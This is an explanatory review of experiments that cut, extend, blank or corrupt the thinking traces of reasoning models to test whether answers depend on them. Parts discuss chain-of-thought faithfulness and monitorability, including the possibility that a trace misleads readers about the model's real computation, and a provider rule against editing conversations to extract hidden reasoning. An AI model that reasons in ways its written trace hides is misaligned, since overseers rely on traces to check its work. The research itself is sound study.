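# Cutting, extending and editing the thinking of reasoning models: what the experiments show

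## What is a thinking trace, and how can an experimenter change it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long thinking trace before it writes a response for the reader. For a mathematics problem, the trace contains calculations, false starts and second thoughts, in more or less ordinary language. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

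A model's answer may not depend on its whole thinking trace, even though the trace looks like an account of how the model reached that answer. The answer might already be certain after a tenth of the text, with the rest making no difference. Researchers can't settle this by reading more traces, so they change the trace and see what happens to the answer. They cut the trace short, extend it, blank it out or write something false into it.

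### How the model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in everything written so far, runs one round of computation and adds one token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". S₀ is the user's question. Only the text passes from one step to the next, apart from some intermediate results that software stores to save time and that the model could recompute from the text. The paper compares the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory vanishes every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board each time. This person can solve a long problem, but only by using what is on the board.

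The written text also lets a model do more work than one step allows. Within a step, information flows only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token, so a long enough series of calculations, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text.

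A special start-of-think token opens the thinking trace, and an end-of-think token closes it. Everything after that is the response. The model generates both parts the same way, one token at a time. The response may contain its own worked solution, so a model without a trace can still work through a calculation there.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to think at length. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the system sampled 16 outputs and scored them by fixed rules. These gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the markers, but did not grade the reasoning itself. Training then made the outputs that scored above their group's average more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its outputs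 grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including training on example traces in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language.

Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning takes less computation. DeepSeek trained smaller models to reproduce R1's way of reasoning, and editing experiments use these "distilled" models very often. They are built on the open Qwen and Llama models and range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed only 1,000 questions with traces copied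 from a Google Gemini model, and 26 minutes of training on 16 processors. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the copied solutions correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. How a model learned to reason could affect the results of editing experiments. Reinforcement learning favours rechecking if it tends to lead to correct answers, while a model trained by imitation may learn to write "Wait" without learning everything that made it useful.

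### Why editing works, and who can do it

A model has no separate memory of having written its trace. If an experimenter deletes the second half or changes a number, the model continues from the altered text just as it would have from the original. In practice, it treats any text after the start-of-think marker as its own earlier output. An experimenter who has the weights therefore only needs to put text there and let the model continue, which takes a few lines of code.

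As of late 2026, outsiders can do very little of this with closed models. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting gives access to the raw trace. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the trace that they must send back unchanged. Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject "prefilling", where a developer writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues it. Developers can turn thinking off in Claude Sonnet 5, but not in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5.

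Anthropic has recently gone further and restricted changes to the conversation around a trace. On Claude Fable 5.2, sending back an old thinking block after changing the messages before it causes an error, unless the developer agrees to have the block removed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the restriction is meant to prevent distillation. Users could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and then train a rival model on it. The rule isn't aimed at researchers, but it also stops them from changing the earlier messages while keeping the trace.

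The other large providers have similar rules. OpenAI returns reasoning only as opaque items and offers a setting for reasoning effort, which cannot be "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can cap the number of tokens, but if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, they may pay for a request that returns no answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries, encrypted "thought signatures" and adjustable thinking levels. Some older Gemini models accept a thinking budget of zero, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not.

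An outsider can make a closed model think more or less, and can turn thinking off in some models, but cannot choose where to cut the trace or change a line of it. The companies can do all of this to their own models. Most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Five interventions on one problem

A baker makes 14 trays of 12 rolls and sells 95 rolls. How many are left? A model's thinking trace for this problem might have four sentences: "14 trays of 12 is 168 rolls. 168 minus 95 is 73. Wait, let me check the multiplication: 140 plus 28 is 168. So 73 rolls are left." The end-of-think marker follows, and then a response giving 73.

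Truncation keeps only the first part of a finished trace. The experimenter might keep the first sentence, delete the other three, and add the end-of-think marker and the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer immediately, and its answer is called a forced answer. If the forced answer is 73, the model didn't need the last three sentences to reach it. The experimenter can repeat this at every sentence to find the convergence point, which is the earliest cut from which every forced answer matches the final answer. Alternatively, the experimenter can add nothing after the cut and let the model continue thinking, which is called free continuation.

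In early exit, a program monitors the trace while the model is still writing it and inserts the end-of-think marker when some signal suggests that the answer is settled. If that signal is high confidence in 73 after the second sentence, the model never writes its check of the multiplication. Researchers use truncation mostly to study a trace, but early exit is mostly a way to save money, and the program has to choose the stopping point before the rest of the trace exists.

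An experimenter can also extend the trace. When the model is about to produce the end-of-think marker after the fourth sentence, the experimenter blocks the marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues thinking. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model was counting the letter r in "raspberry" and was about to stop at 2. After the experimenters added "Wait", it rechecked the word and answered 3. They use the term "budget forcing" both for inserting the end marker early to shorten thinking and for suppressing it to lengthen thinking.

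In empty thinking, the experimenter supplies the start-of-think and end-of-think markers with only a blank or a dummy sentence between them. The model then goes straight to its response.

The last intervention, insertion, changes what the trace contains. The experimenter rewrites the first sentence as "14 trays of 12 is 158 rolls", deletes the rest and lets the model continue. A model that builds on the false number will reach 63, but if it rechecks the multiplication it may still reach 73. The inserted text can also be a hint, irrelevant chatter or another model's reasoning.

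### Where the method came from

The basic test is older than today's reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant that reasoned in writing only because the prompt told it to think step by step, and its reasoning ran to about four sentences. They took eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, cut each piece after every sentence (and once before the first), and asked for an answer each time. They then plotted how often the early answer matched the answer after the full reasoning, and measured the area over that curve. An area near zero means that the answer hardly ever changed. On easy school science questions the area was 0.02, and the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems it was 0.44, and the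 reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The area had little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions it was the second largest, 0.26, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. These numbers do not apply to reasoning models, whose traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, offer many more places to cut, and contain rechecking that the 2023 model seldom had room for.

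### Need, sufficiency and influence

It is easy to run three questions together here. Does the model need the trace to get the answer? Is part of the trace enough? Does altering the trace alter the answer? Empty thinking bears on need, truncation and early exit on sufficiency, and insertion on influence. (Extension fits none of them neatly, since it asks whether more than the whole trace would be better still.)

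The answers can differ for the same model on the same problem. A strong model can probably work out 14 × 12 − 95 without a trace, but if it is given a trace that puts the product at 158 instead of 168, it may still answer 63. The reverse can also happen in principle. A model may fail a hard problem when its thinking is empty, yet notice the error when one line of its trace is corrupted and still answer correctly. Judged by that edit alone, the trace would seem not to matter. And even if the first half of a trace is enough, the model may not have needed that half.

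Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning influences the answer. They had another model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. In one question, the correct calculation was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. This is hard to explain if the text had no influence on the answer. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if such edits rarely change the answer, the trace may be more for show than a part of how the model reaches it. But a model that is good at correcting errors would also rarely change its answer. They rightly note that existing tests do not separate cases where a model must reason in writing from cases where it merely tends to.

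Interventions also have side effects. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve, and on two tasks it fell slightly, possibly because the model's training data contained no such text. A blank trace or an abrupt cut may lower accuracy for the same reason, so an experimenter who sees accuracy fall cannot assume that the model needed the missing words.

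Answering the three questions does not settle whether the trace truthfully describes the computation, a property researchers call faithfulness. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from those before it. It needs the first five to get 42, and changing any of them would make the result wrong, but the list does not explain how the program got 42. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads them back, and then the list would mislead anyone who read it literally. So a trace can be necessary and influential without being an explanation, though this does not show that real models use private codes. Korbak and colleagues think that models mostly use the words in their traces much as people do, because the models learned from human text, but they accept that traces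 leave things out.

### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions come up again and again in these experiments.

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, much like the one about the baker.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition mathematics problems of varying difficulty.
- AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. The 2024 papers have 30 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
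- GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates scored 69.7%.
- MMLU draws multiple-choice questions, largely from exams, in 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities.

A forced answer is less informative on multiple-choice questions. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU give four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and some early answers will match the final one by luck. That almost never happens on AIME, but a year's papers contain only 30 problems, so a single question changes the score by more than three percentage points.

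## How early does the answer stop changing?

The convergence point is where in a trace the model's answer stops changing. To find it, an experimenter cuts a saved, finished trace at many points, usually after every sentence, and forces an answer at each cut. The text added at each cut ends with a cue such as "The final answer is", which the model completes. Most researchers have the model take its most likely token at every step, so that the forced answer doesn't depend on random sampling. A checker then compares each forced answer with the final one. It must treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, or it will report changes that never happened.

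Each forced answer continues from the saved trace but is not added to it, so an answer forced at one cut cannot affect the answer forced at the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's final answer is 18, and an experimenter forces an answer at ten evenly spaced cuts, the last one at the end of the trace.

| Cut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
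| Forced answer | 7 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The answer 18 first appears at cut 4, but at cut 5 the model answers 12 again. From cut 6 on, every forced answer is 18, so the convergence point is cut 6, or 60% of the way through the trace. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) shows a real trace in which the answer similarly went from 107 to 106 and back to 107. For this reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures separately whether the model can give the correct answer at a cut and whether it still gives it at every later cut. If 18 is correct, the model can give the right answer at cut 4 but doesn't settle on it until cut 6.

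An experimenter can find the convergence point only once the trace is complete. At cut 3, for example, the model has given 12 twice in a row, and the forced answers so far give no sign that the answer will change. A single stray answer can also move the convergence point a long way. If cut 9 had given 12, convergence would come at cut 10, even though the model had answered 18 at cuts 6, 7 and 8. The convergence point also doesn't depend on whether 18 is correct.

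### Convergence on different tasks

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut the traces of a 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model after every sentence and divided the convergence point by the number of sentences. The example above would score 0.6. On the factual questions in NaturalQuestions, scores peaked near 0, so the model usually gave its final answer with almost no thinking. Scores peaked around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. These peaks are the most common values, not averages, and many traces converged earlier. For mathematics, Liu and Wang report that answers typically converge after 60% of the steps. Four other models showed similar trends, and larger models generally converged earlier.

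The model got only 35% of NaturalQuestions right, so its early convergence on factual questions doesn't mean that it knew the facts. Presumably it either recalled a fact or didn't, and further thinking seldom changed that.

The same fraction can also mean very different amounts of text. The model used about 236 tokens per problem on GSM8K, so the last fifth is roughly 50 tokens, enough for one quick check. It used about 8,500 per problem on AIME, so the last tenth is about 850 tokens.

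Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, counted how often the forced answer switches, starting from the answer the model gives before any thinking. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries on average across four very different tasks. "Decide early" describes tool selection much better than mathematics. In tool selection, where the model picks one tool from a list, 98% of traces never switched. The figure was 59% for multiple-choice questions and 54% when the model had to write a search query. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, only 19% of traces never switched, and the average was seven switches per trace.

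Many of the switches are brief. Datta and colleagues count a "transient flip" when the model leaves an answer and returns to it within a few sentences, and they found about three per numeric trace. They then smoothed the sequences by accepting a new answer only after it had held for several sentences. Requiring two in a row in the worked example would remove the 18 at cut 4 and the 12 at cut 5, leaving 7, then 12, then 18. Smoothing reduced the switches in numeric traces from 7.2 to 1.6. It also raised the share of thinking after the last switch from 43% to 52%, because stray answers late in the trace no longer counted. Datta and colleagues argue that these short reversals are unlikely to be real changes of decision. That is plausible, but they don't test it, and some flips could reflect a calculation that really was in doubt.

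Qwen3-4B switched answers more often on harder questions, averaging 14 switches per trace on AIME 2026. Only 16% of the thinking on that benchmark came after the last switch (33% with smoothing). The share was 46% on GPQA-Diamond and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The model got only 5% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right, so an answer can stop changing halfway through the thinking and still be wrong.

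In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens, on 1,276 hard problems and a more varied set of 2,275. Overall, 54% of the thinking on the hard problems and 64% on the varied set came after the answer had stopped changing. The shares were 65% and 67% in traces that finished with a correct answer, and 59% on both sets in traces that finished with a wrong one. Wrong answers therefore settle proportionally almost as early as right ones, and the long stretch of thinking that follows doesn't change them.

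The 59% describes only the checks that failed, so it doesn't show that checking is useless. By definition, the answer doesn't change after the convergence point, so a check that corrects a mistake must come before it. A trace with such a check counts as one that converged late on a correct answer.

Reading the trace would not have shown when the answer stopped changing. Lorup searched for explicit statements such as "the answer is ..." that the rest of the trace never contradicted, and only 8% to 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking came after such a statement. Forced answers indicate that 54% to 64% of the thinking came after the answer had stopped changing.

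### The commitment boundary

A forced answer shows which answer the model would give, but not its confidence in that answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The study covered three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, and Qwen3-14B. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

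For a trace of n sentences, let Xᵢ be the question, the first i sentences of thinking, the end-of-think marker and the answer cue. The step confidence is

pᵢ = max P(· | Xᵢ), for i from 0 to n,

which is the probability of the likeliest next token, and so of the first token of the forced answer. (Their paper prints "arg max", which would give the token itself instead of its probability.) p₀ is the confidence with no thinking, and pₙ the confidence after the whole trace. The change at each sentence is Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and the sentence with the largest Δᵢ is the "commitment boundary". Suppose confidence in the worked example ran 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and then stayed at 0.9. The largest jump would be 0.6, at cut 6, and the boundary would fall on the convergence point.

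The two need not coincide. As defined, pᵢ is the model's confidence in whichever answer is most likely at the time, so if the model had suddenly become sure of 12 at cut 2, the boundary could fall there. An appendix to the same paper instead describes pᵢ as the probability of the first token of the *final* answer, which would reduce this problem.

The jump in confidence is usually sharp. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence in that model's MATH-500 traces clustered near its starting or final level, with little in between, and a single sentence often accounted for most of the change.

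The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the thinking tokens, depending on the benchmark, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%.

Before the boundary, the models sometimes favored an answer they later dropped. Scalena and colleagues recorded a "mid-guess" whenever the model's confidence was more than halfway from p₀ to pₙ but its forced answer differed from the final one. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The model tended to make the same mid-guesses across different traces for the same problem. After the boundary, mid-guesses almost vanished, but the wording barely changed. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after the boundary. Readers therefore can't tell from a "but" or "wait" whether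 the answer might still change.

These results apply to a selected group of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a problem that the model answered correctly without thinking, and every trace in which the full thinking raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for finding where thinking contributes, but it also removes many of the cases where the model had its answer from the start, which Datta and colleagues found to be common on multiple-choice questions. The average boundary is therefore later than it would be over all problems. Excluding traces with only a small rise in confidence may also make sudden jumps look more typical than they are.

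They also dropped traces where two different answers began with the same token, because pᵢ can't be used to distinguish 49 from 420 if both begin with the token "4". This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma 4's on AIME 2025, so Gemma's result on that benchmark is based on few traces.

### Corrupting the numbers

Scalena and colleagues call the thinking after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They either cut the trace at the boundary and altered numbers in the part they kept, or kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. In both conditions, they picked a percentage of the numbers at random, shifted each up or down by 1 to 5, and made the model answer again. The table gives the share of runs in which the answer stayed the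 same.

| Numbers altered | Alterations before the boundary | Alterations after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

In every trace kept for the experiment, the unaltered text up to the boundary reproduced the final answer. This is good evidence that the earlier thinking is enough to produce the answer. But the results don't fit the claim that later thinking has no influence. If that were true, the answer should have stayed the same almost every time, however many numbers in the later sentences were wrong, but it did so in only 72% of runs.

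A likely explanation is that later sentences often restate the result, and the forced answer comes directly after them, so the model may simply copy a wrong number from the end of its trace. That would still be influence, though a shallow kind. It would be hard to notice in an unaltered trace, where the later sentences usually agree with the earlier ones. The 95% can fairly be read as showing that later sentences have little influence under light corruption, but not that they have none.

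The gap between the two columns is also hard to interpret because the conditions differ in more than where the errors are. The model has only the damaged text when the alterations come before the boundary, but when they come after it, the model still has an intact copy of the earlier reasoning, which is enough by itself to produce the answer. The answer would probably stay the same more often in the second condition even if both parts of the trace mattered equally. The same percentage can also mean different numbers of errors, since the two parts can contain different amounts of arithmetic.

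A fairer comparison would damage the early numbers and leave the later sentences in place. If the answer then survived more than 61% or 27% of the time, the later thinking would be acting as a backup, a function that truncation can't detect. Scalena and colleagues didn't run this condition, and they tested only one model on one benchmark.

Their list of limitations is more cautious than their main text. They warn against treating the later thinking as useless, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer. The later thinking might still affect the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions. They also acknowledge that the answer cue pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

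### Stopping without hindsight

Finding the convergence point requires the whole trace, so it saves no computation. The same researchers also tried stopping traces while the model was still writing them.

The obvious rule is to stop when several forced answers in a row agree. In the worked example, stopping after two matching answers would return 12 at cut 3, while waiting for three would return 18 at cut 8. Liu and Wang required the answer to stay the same for ten sentences in a row. On MATH-500 this reduced the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's token use by 75%, but accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. On AIME accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. The rule helped only on the factual questions, where accuracy rose from 35% to 38%. Ten sentences is a short stretch of a long calculation, and a model can easily give the same wrong answer throughout it.

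Lorup applied the rule to answers 2,048 tokens apart, so three in a row spanned over 4,000 tokens. The losses were smaller, at 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the others. When the rule required only two in a row, the losses were 13.7 and 4.5 points. On the hard problems, the three-answer rule used 45% of the original tokens. Stopping at the true convergence point would have used 44% with no loss, so the rule saved about the right amount of thinking overall but stopped many traces in the wrong place.

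Liu and Wang also tried making the end-of-think marker more likely at every step, by an amount that grows when the model strongly favours some token. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 68%. Their third method, which worked much better, trained a small network to predict whether the answer had converged from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. This saved 17% of the tokens on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by one point, which is one problem in their test set of only 100.

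Datta and colleagues used a simpler probe, a single linear formula applied to the activations at the end of each sentence. A version trained on all four tasks saved about 500 tokens per numeric problem, a quarter of the thinking, and lost 1.3 points. Saving more tokens increased the loss. The paper's text gives a loss of roughly 4% for 1,000 tokens saved, but its detailed results show a loss of 19 points for 1,048 tokens. Stopping at random saved 952 tokens and lost 22 points.

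Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, using only MATH-500, that takes in the activations of several recent sentences and classifies each sentence as no guess, mid-guess or final guess. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final guess" kept 89% of its full accuracy on that benchmark and saved 39% of its thinking. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probe also beat cutting every trace at a fixed percentage, both on MATH-500 and on the other three benchmarks, so it must respond to something in the individual trace. It was least useful on ZebraLogic, where it saved only 6% of the thinking and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

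Lorup's preferred solution was to train the model to write less. Concise-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after two rounds of training, mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. On 8,983 new problems, it used 66% as many tokens as the original, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. On the two sets where Lorup had measured convergence, 86% of the thinking it saved would have come after the convergence point. The training hurt performance on the longest problems. When both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original did.

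Lorup also used forced answers to decide whether to sample a second trace, rather than when to stop the first. Sampling a second trace and checking whether it agrees with the first is a common way to raise accuracy. Lorup skipped the second trace whenever the first trace's final answer matched its last two forced answers. In a test with criteria fixed in advance, this rule gave correct answers to 1,979 of 2,310 problems, compared with 1,984 for always sampling two traces, and used two thirds as many tokens.

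### Why the estimates differ so much

In these studies, the answer stops changing as early as the very start of the trace, for most factual questions and tool selection, and as late as nine tenths of the way through, for Liu and Wang's model on AIME. Gemma 4's answer often stopped changing after only 13% to 23% of the trace, even on problems that the model could not solve without thinking. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured and which problems they kept.

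Difficulty clearly matters within one study, where Liu and Wang's peaks for a single model rise from near 0 to 0.9 as the tasks get harder. Scalena and colleagues found that difficulty mattered less than the choice of model, but they had already removed the problems each model could solve without thinking, which probably hides part of the effect.

The model matters partly because some models write much more after their answer has settled. Concise-9B needed fewer tokens on average to converge than Qwen3.5-9B (about 4,500 instead of 5,100), but its median convergence point came later in the trace, at 56% instead of 36%, because it wrote much less afterwards. An early convergence point, measured as a percentage of the trace, may therefore reflect how much a model writes after settling rather than how quickly it settles.

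The spacing of the cuts can make the estimate too late or too early. Lorup calls the 2,048-token spacing conservative, because an answer may have settled well before the next cut reveals it. But wide spacing also hides brief changes. If the experimenter in the worked example had used only the even-numbered cuts, the answers would have been 12, 18, 18, 18, 18. The answer would seem to converge at cut 4, because the return to 12 at cut 5 would have been missed. Datta and colleagues found seven switches per numeric trace when they cut at every sentence, so widely spaced cuts could miss many changes.

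The result also depends on whether researchers look for an answer that stays the same or one that stays correct. Liu and Wang compared forced answers with the model's own final answer, right or wrong, and found a peak of 0.8 on MATH-500. On the same benchmark, Brown and colleagues looked for a correct answer that stayed correct, and their medians for three models were between 0.19 and 0.32. Those medians exclude the 12% to 16% of traces in which no correct answer settled early. The stricter requirement can't explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different models and one reported a peak while the other reported medians.

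The choice of problems has a similar effect. Including many questions that the model can answer immediately, as Datta and colleagues did with tool selection, moves the average towards zero. All of these estimates also assume that a forced answer shows what the model has worked out so far. If an interrupted model can't state a result it has nearly reached, its answer will seem to settle later than it did.

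## Does a forced answer show what the model has worked out?

A convergence point is only as reliable as the forced answers used to find it. In the baker's problem, suppose an experimenter cuts the trace after "14 trays of 12 is 168 rolls" and forces an answer. If the added text leaves room only for a number, the model may write 168, the last number it calculated, which understates how far it had got, since it was one subtraction away from the answer. If the added text is just the end-of-think marker, the model may do the subtraction in its response and write 73. The experimenter will then conclude that the first sentence was enough, which overstates how far the model had got when the trace was cut.

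### Eight free continuations against one forced answer

A sudden demand for an answer may work badly because the model's training included no such demands. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that can run with or without thinking, was trained on examples with complete traces and examples with empty ones. It was not trained to answer from unfinished thinking, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that it could. To stop a trace partway, a user adds a sentence in the model's own voice saying that time is short and the solution must come now, followed by the end-of-think marker.

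Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, measured how much a blunter way of forcing an answer can miss. They collected complete outputs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with thinking on and off, and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and cut them at every tenth of their length. To force an answer, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, then let the model write up to 64 tokens. For comparison, they sampled eight free continuations from the same cut and counted how many ended in the correct answer. Their formula for the forced answer has no end-of-think marker, so the added text seems to fall in the middle of the thinking.

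With thinking on and 10% of the trace kept, Qwen3-32B got at least six of the eight continuations right on 70% of the MATH-500 problems, but its forced answers were right on 34%. Wang and Zhu call this difference the detection–extraction gap. They count 208 problems that were recoverable, meaning that the continuations succeeded, but on which the forced answer failed. That is 42% of all 500 problems and about 59% of the recoverable ones, although their abstract gives 42% as the share of recoverable ones. The gap was wider for gpt-oss-120b, whose continuations succeeded on 92% of problems and whose forced answers were right on 22%.

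One of the problems was 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100. The sum is fifty pairs, each worth −1, so the answer is −50. All eight continuations from the 10% cut reached −50, but the forced answer was 50, and was still 50 with 80% of the trace in place. Another problem applied the function f(x) = 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and asked for the square root of the result. The successive values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four steps. Intermediate results like this made up 30% of the 208 failures. Another 11% were slips such as a wrong sign, and the remaining 59% were outputs of one or two characters.

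Wang and Zhu also give a mathematical bound on the gap. Let P_free(a\*) be the probability that a free continuation ends in the correct answer a\*, and P_forced(a\*) the probability that the forced answer is a\*. The gap is

g = P_free(a\*) − P_forced(a\*).

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event A:

d_TV = max |P_free(A) − P_forced(A)|.

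"The answer is a\*" is one such event, and the largest difference can't be smaller than the difference for that event, so g ≤ d_TV. For Qwen3-32B at the 10% cut, the measured gap was 0.54, which means the added text changed the distribution of answers by at least 0.54. (The gap exceeds 70% minus 34%, apparently because it averages over continuations instead of counting problems that pass a threshold.) At the 70% cut, the gap was about 0.05, which fits the idea that a demand for an answer looks more natural near the end of a trace.

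The bound is correct, but it holds whatever causes the gap between forced answers and free continuations. The gap could come from the extra tokens, since a free continuation can run to thousands while a forced answer gets 64. A student given an hour instead of ten seconds might also answer differently, but that wouldn't show that the student had known the answer after ten seconds.

Changing the wording of the demand gives better evidence that forced answers understate progress. Wang and Zhu tried five versions on 100 problems. At the 10% cut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% for Qwen3-32B and from 0% to 26% for gpt-oss-120b. The text before the cut was the same for every version, so the model had worked out just as much under the worst wording, which missed many answers that a better one could get. No wording came near the success of free continuation, about 80% for Qwen3-32B and 94% for gpt-oss-120b.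 Wang and Zhu conclude that the gap is not a matter of format, but the differences between wordings show that format explains some of it, though not all.

### Was the answer already determined?

Wang and Zhu make the stronger claim that the answer is already determined at the early cut but the model can't output it yet. Several of their own results better fit the explanation that the model solves the problem during the free continuation.

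Continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, about 1.05 times the length of the rest of the original trace. That is long enough for the model to have worked out the answer after the cut, rather than just writing down one it already had. The length doesn't prove that it did, since models do keep writing long after their answers have settled.

On 50 problems, Qwen3-32B's continuations were right about 90% of the time even when the trace was cut after only 2%, or roughly 60 tokens, which is hardly enough to restate the question. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens before the 10% cut with random ones, success fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They infer that the answer is deeply embedded in the early text, but a model that ignored the damaged text and started again would produce the same result.

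The most direct test is to remove the early text altogether. Wang and Zhu had the model solve each problem eight times from scratch and took a majority vote. On the problems it could solve, this gave 87.6%, against 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut. The first tenth of the trace added 1.4 percentage points, and the first half added 6.4. Wang and Zhu accept that the early text adds little accuracy on MATH-500, but argue that this fits their view, because the model is good enough at these problems to recover the answer with or without the text. But if the model succeeds about as often without the text, its success with the text isn't evidence for their original claim that the text contains the answer.

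The baseline is also questionable, because in a separate table the same eight-attempt vote scores 71.8% on all of MATH-500, ten points below a single attempt by the same model. A majority vote should rarely do that much worse than one attempt, so the runs probably differed in some other way, such as a tighter limit on length. If 71.8% were a fair baseline, the early text would add more than 1.4 points. But the results from the 2% cut and the scrambled text don't depend on this baseline, and they support the same conclusion as the 87.6% result.

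On the same 50 problems, the accuracy of forced answers rose from 32% at the 2% cut to 91% at the halfway point, while the accuracy of free continuations stayed near 90% throughout. Because free continuations were already that accurate after 60 tokens, they can't show when the model worked out the answer. They show whether the model can still solve the problem from the cut. Forced answers, despite their faults, come closer to showing how much of the solution is already in place.

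### Why thinking mode scored lower

Oddly, in the same study, Qwen3-32B scored lower on MATH-500 with thinking on (82%) than with thinking off (91%), and so did Qwen3-8B (76% and 90%). Yet the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Qwen3-32B a score of 97.2% on this benchmark with thinking on.

A token limit would explain this. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a single token limit covering both the thinking trace and the response. At 2,048 tokens, it scored 54.8% on MATH-500 with thinking and 68.4% without. The gap arose mostly because the thinking runs did not finish. On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 37.4% of the thinking runs finished. Of those, 99.0% were right, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished runs. The model scored 56.9% overall with thinking and 93.1% without.

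Wang and Zhu do not state a token limit for their full runs, but the trace lengths suggest there was one. The traces averaged 2,878 tokens for the larger model and 2,881 for the smaller, which is suspiciously close for two different models. According to Nie and colleagues, 91% of Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500 run past 2,048 tokens and 55% run past 4,096. Even if that 55% had all stopped at 4,096, the average would be at least 0.91 × 2,048 + 0.55 × 2,048, or about 3,000 tokens. The two studies sampled their traces differently, so this isn't proof, but a limit of a few thousand tokens would explain both the short averages and the low scores.

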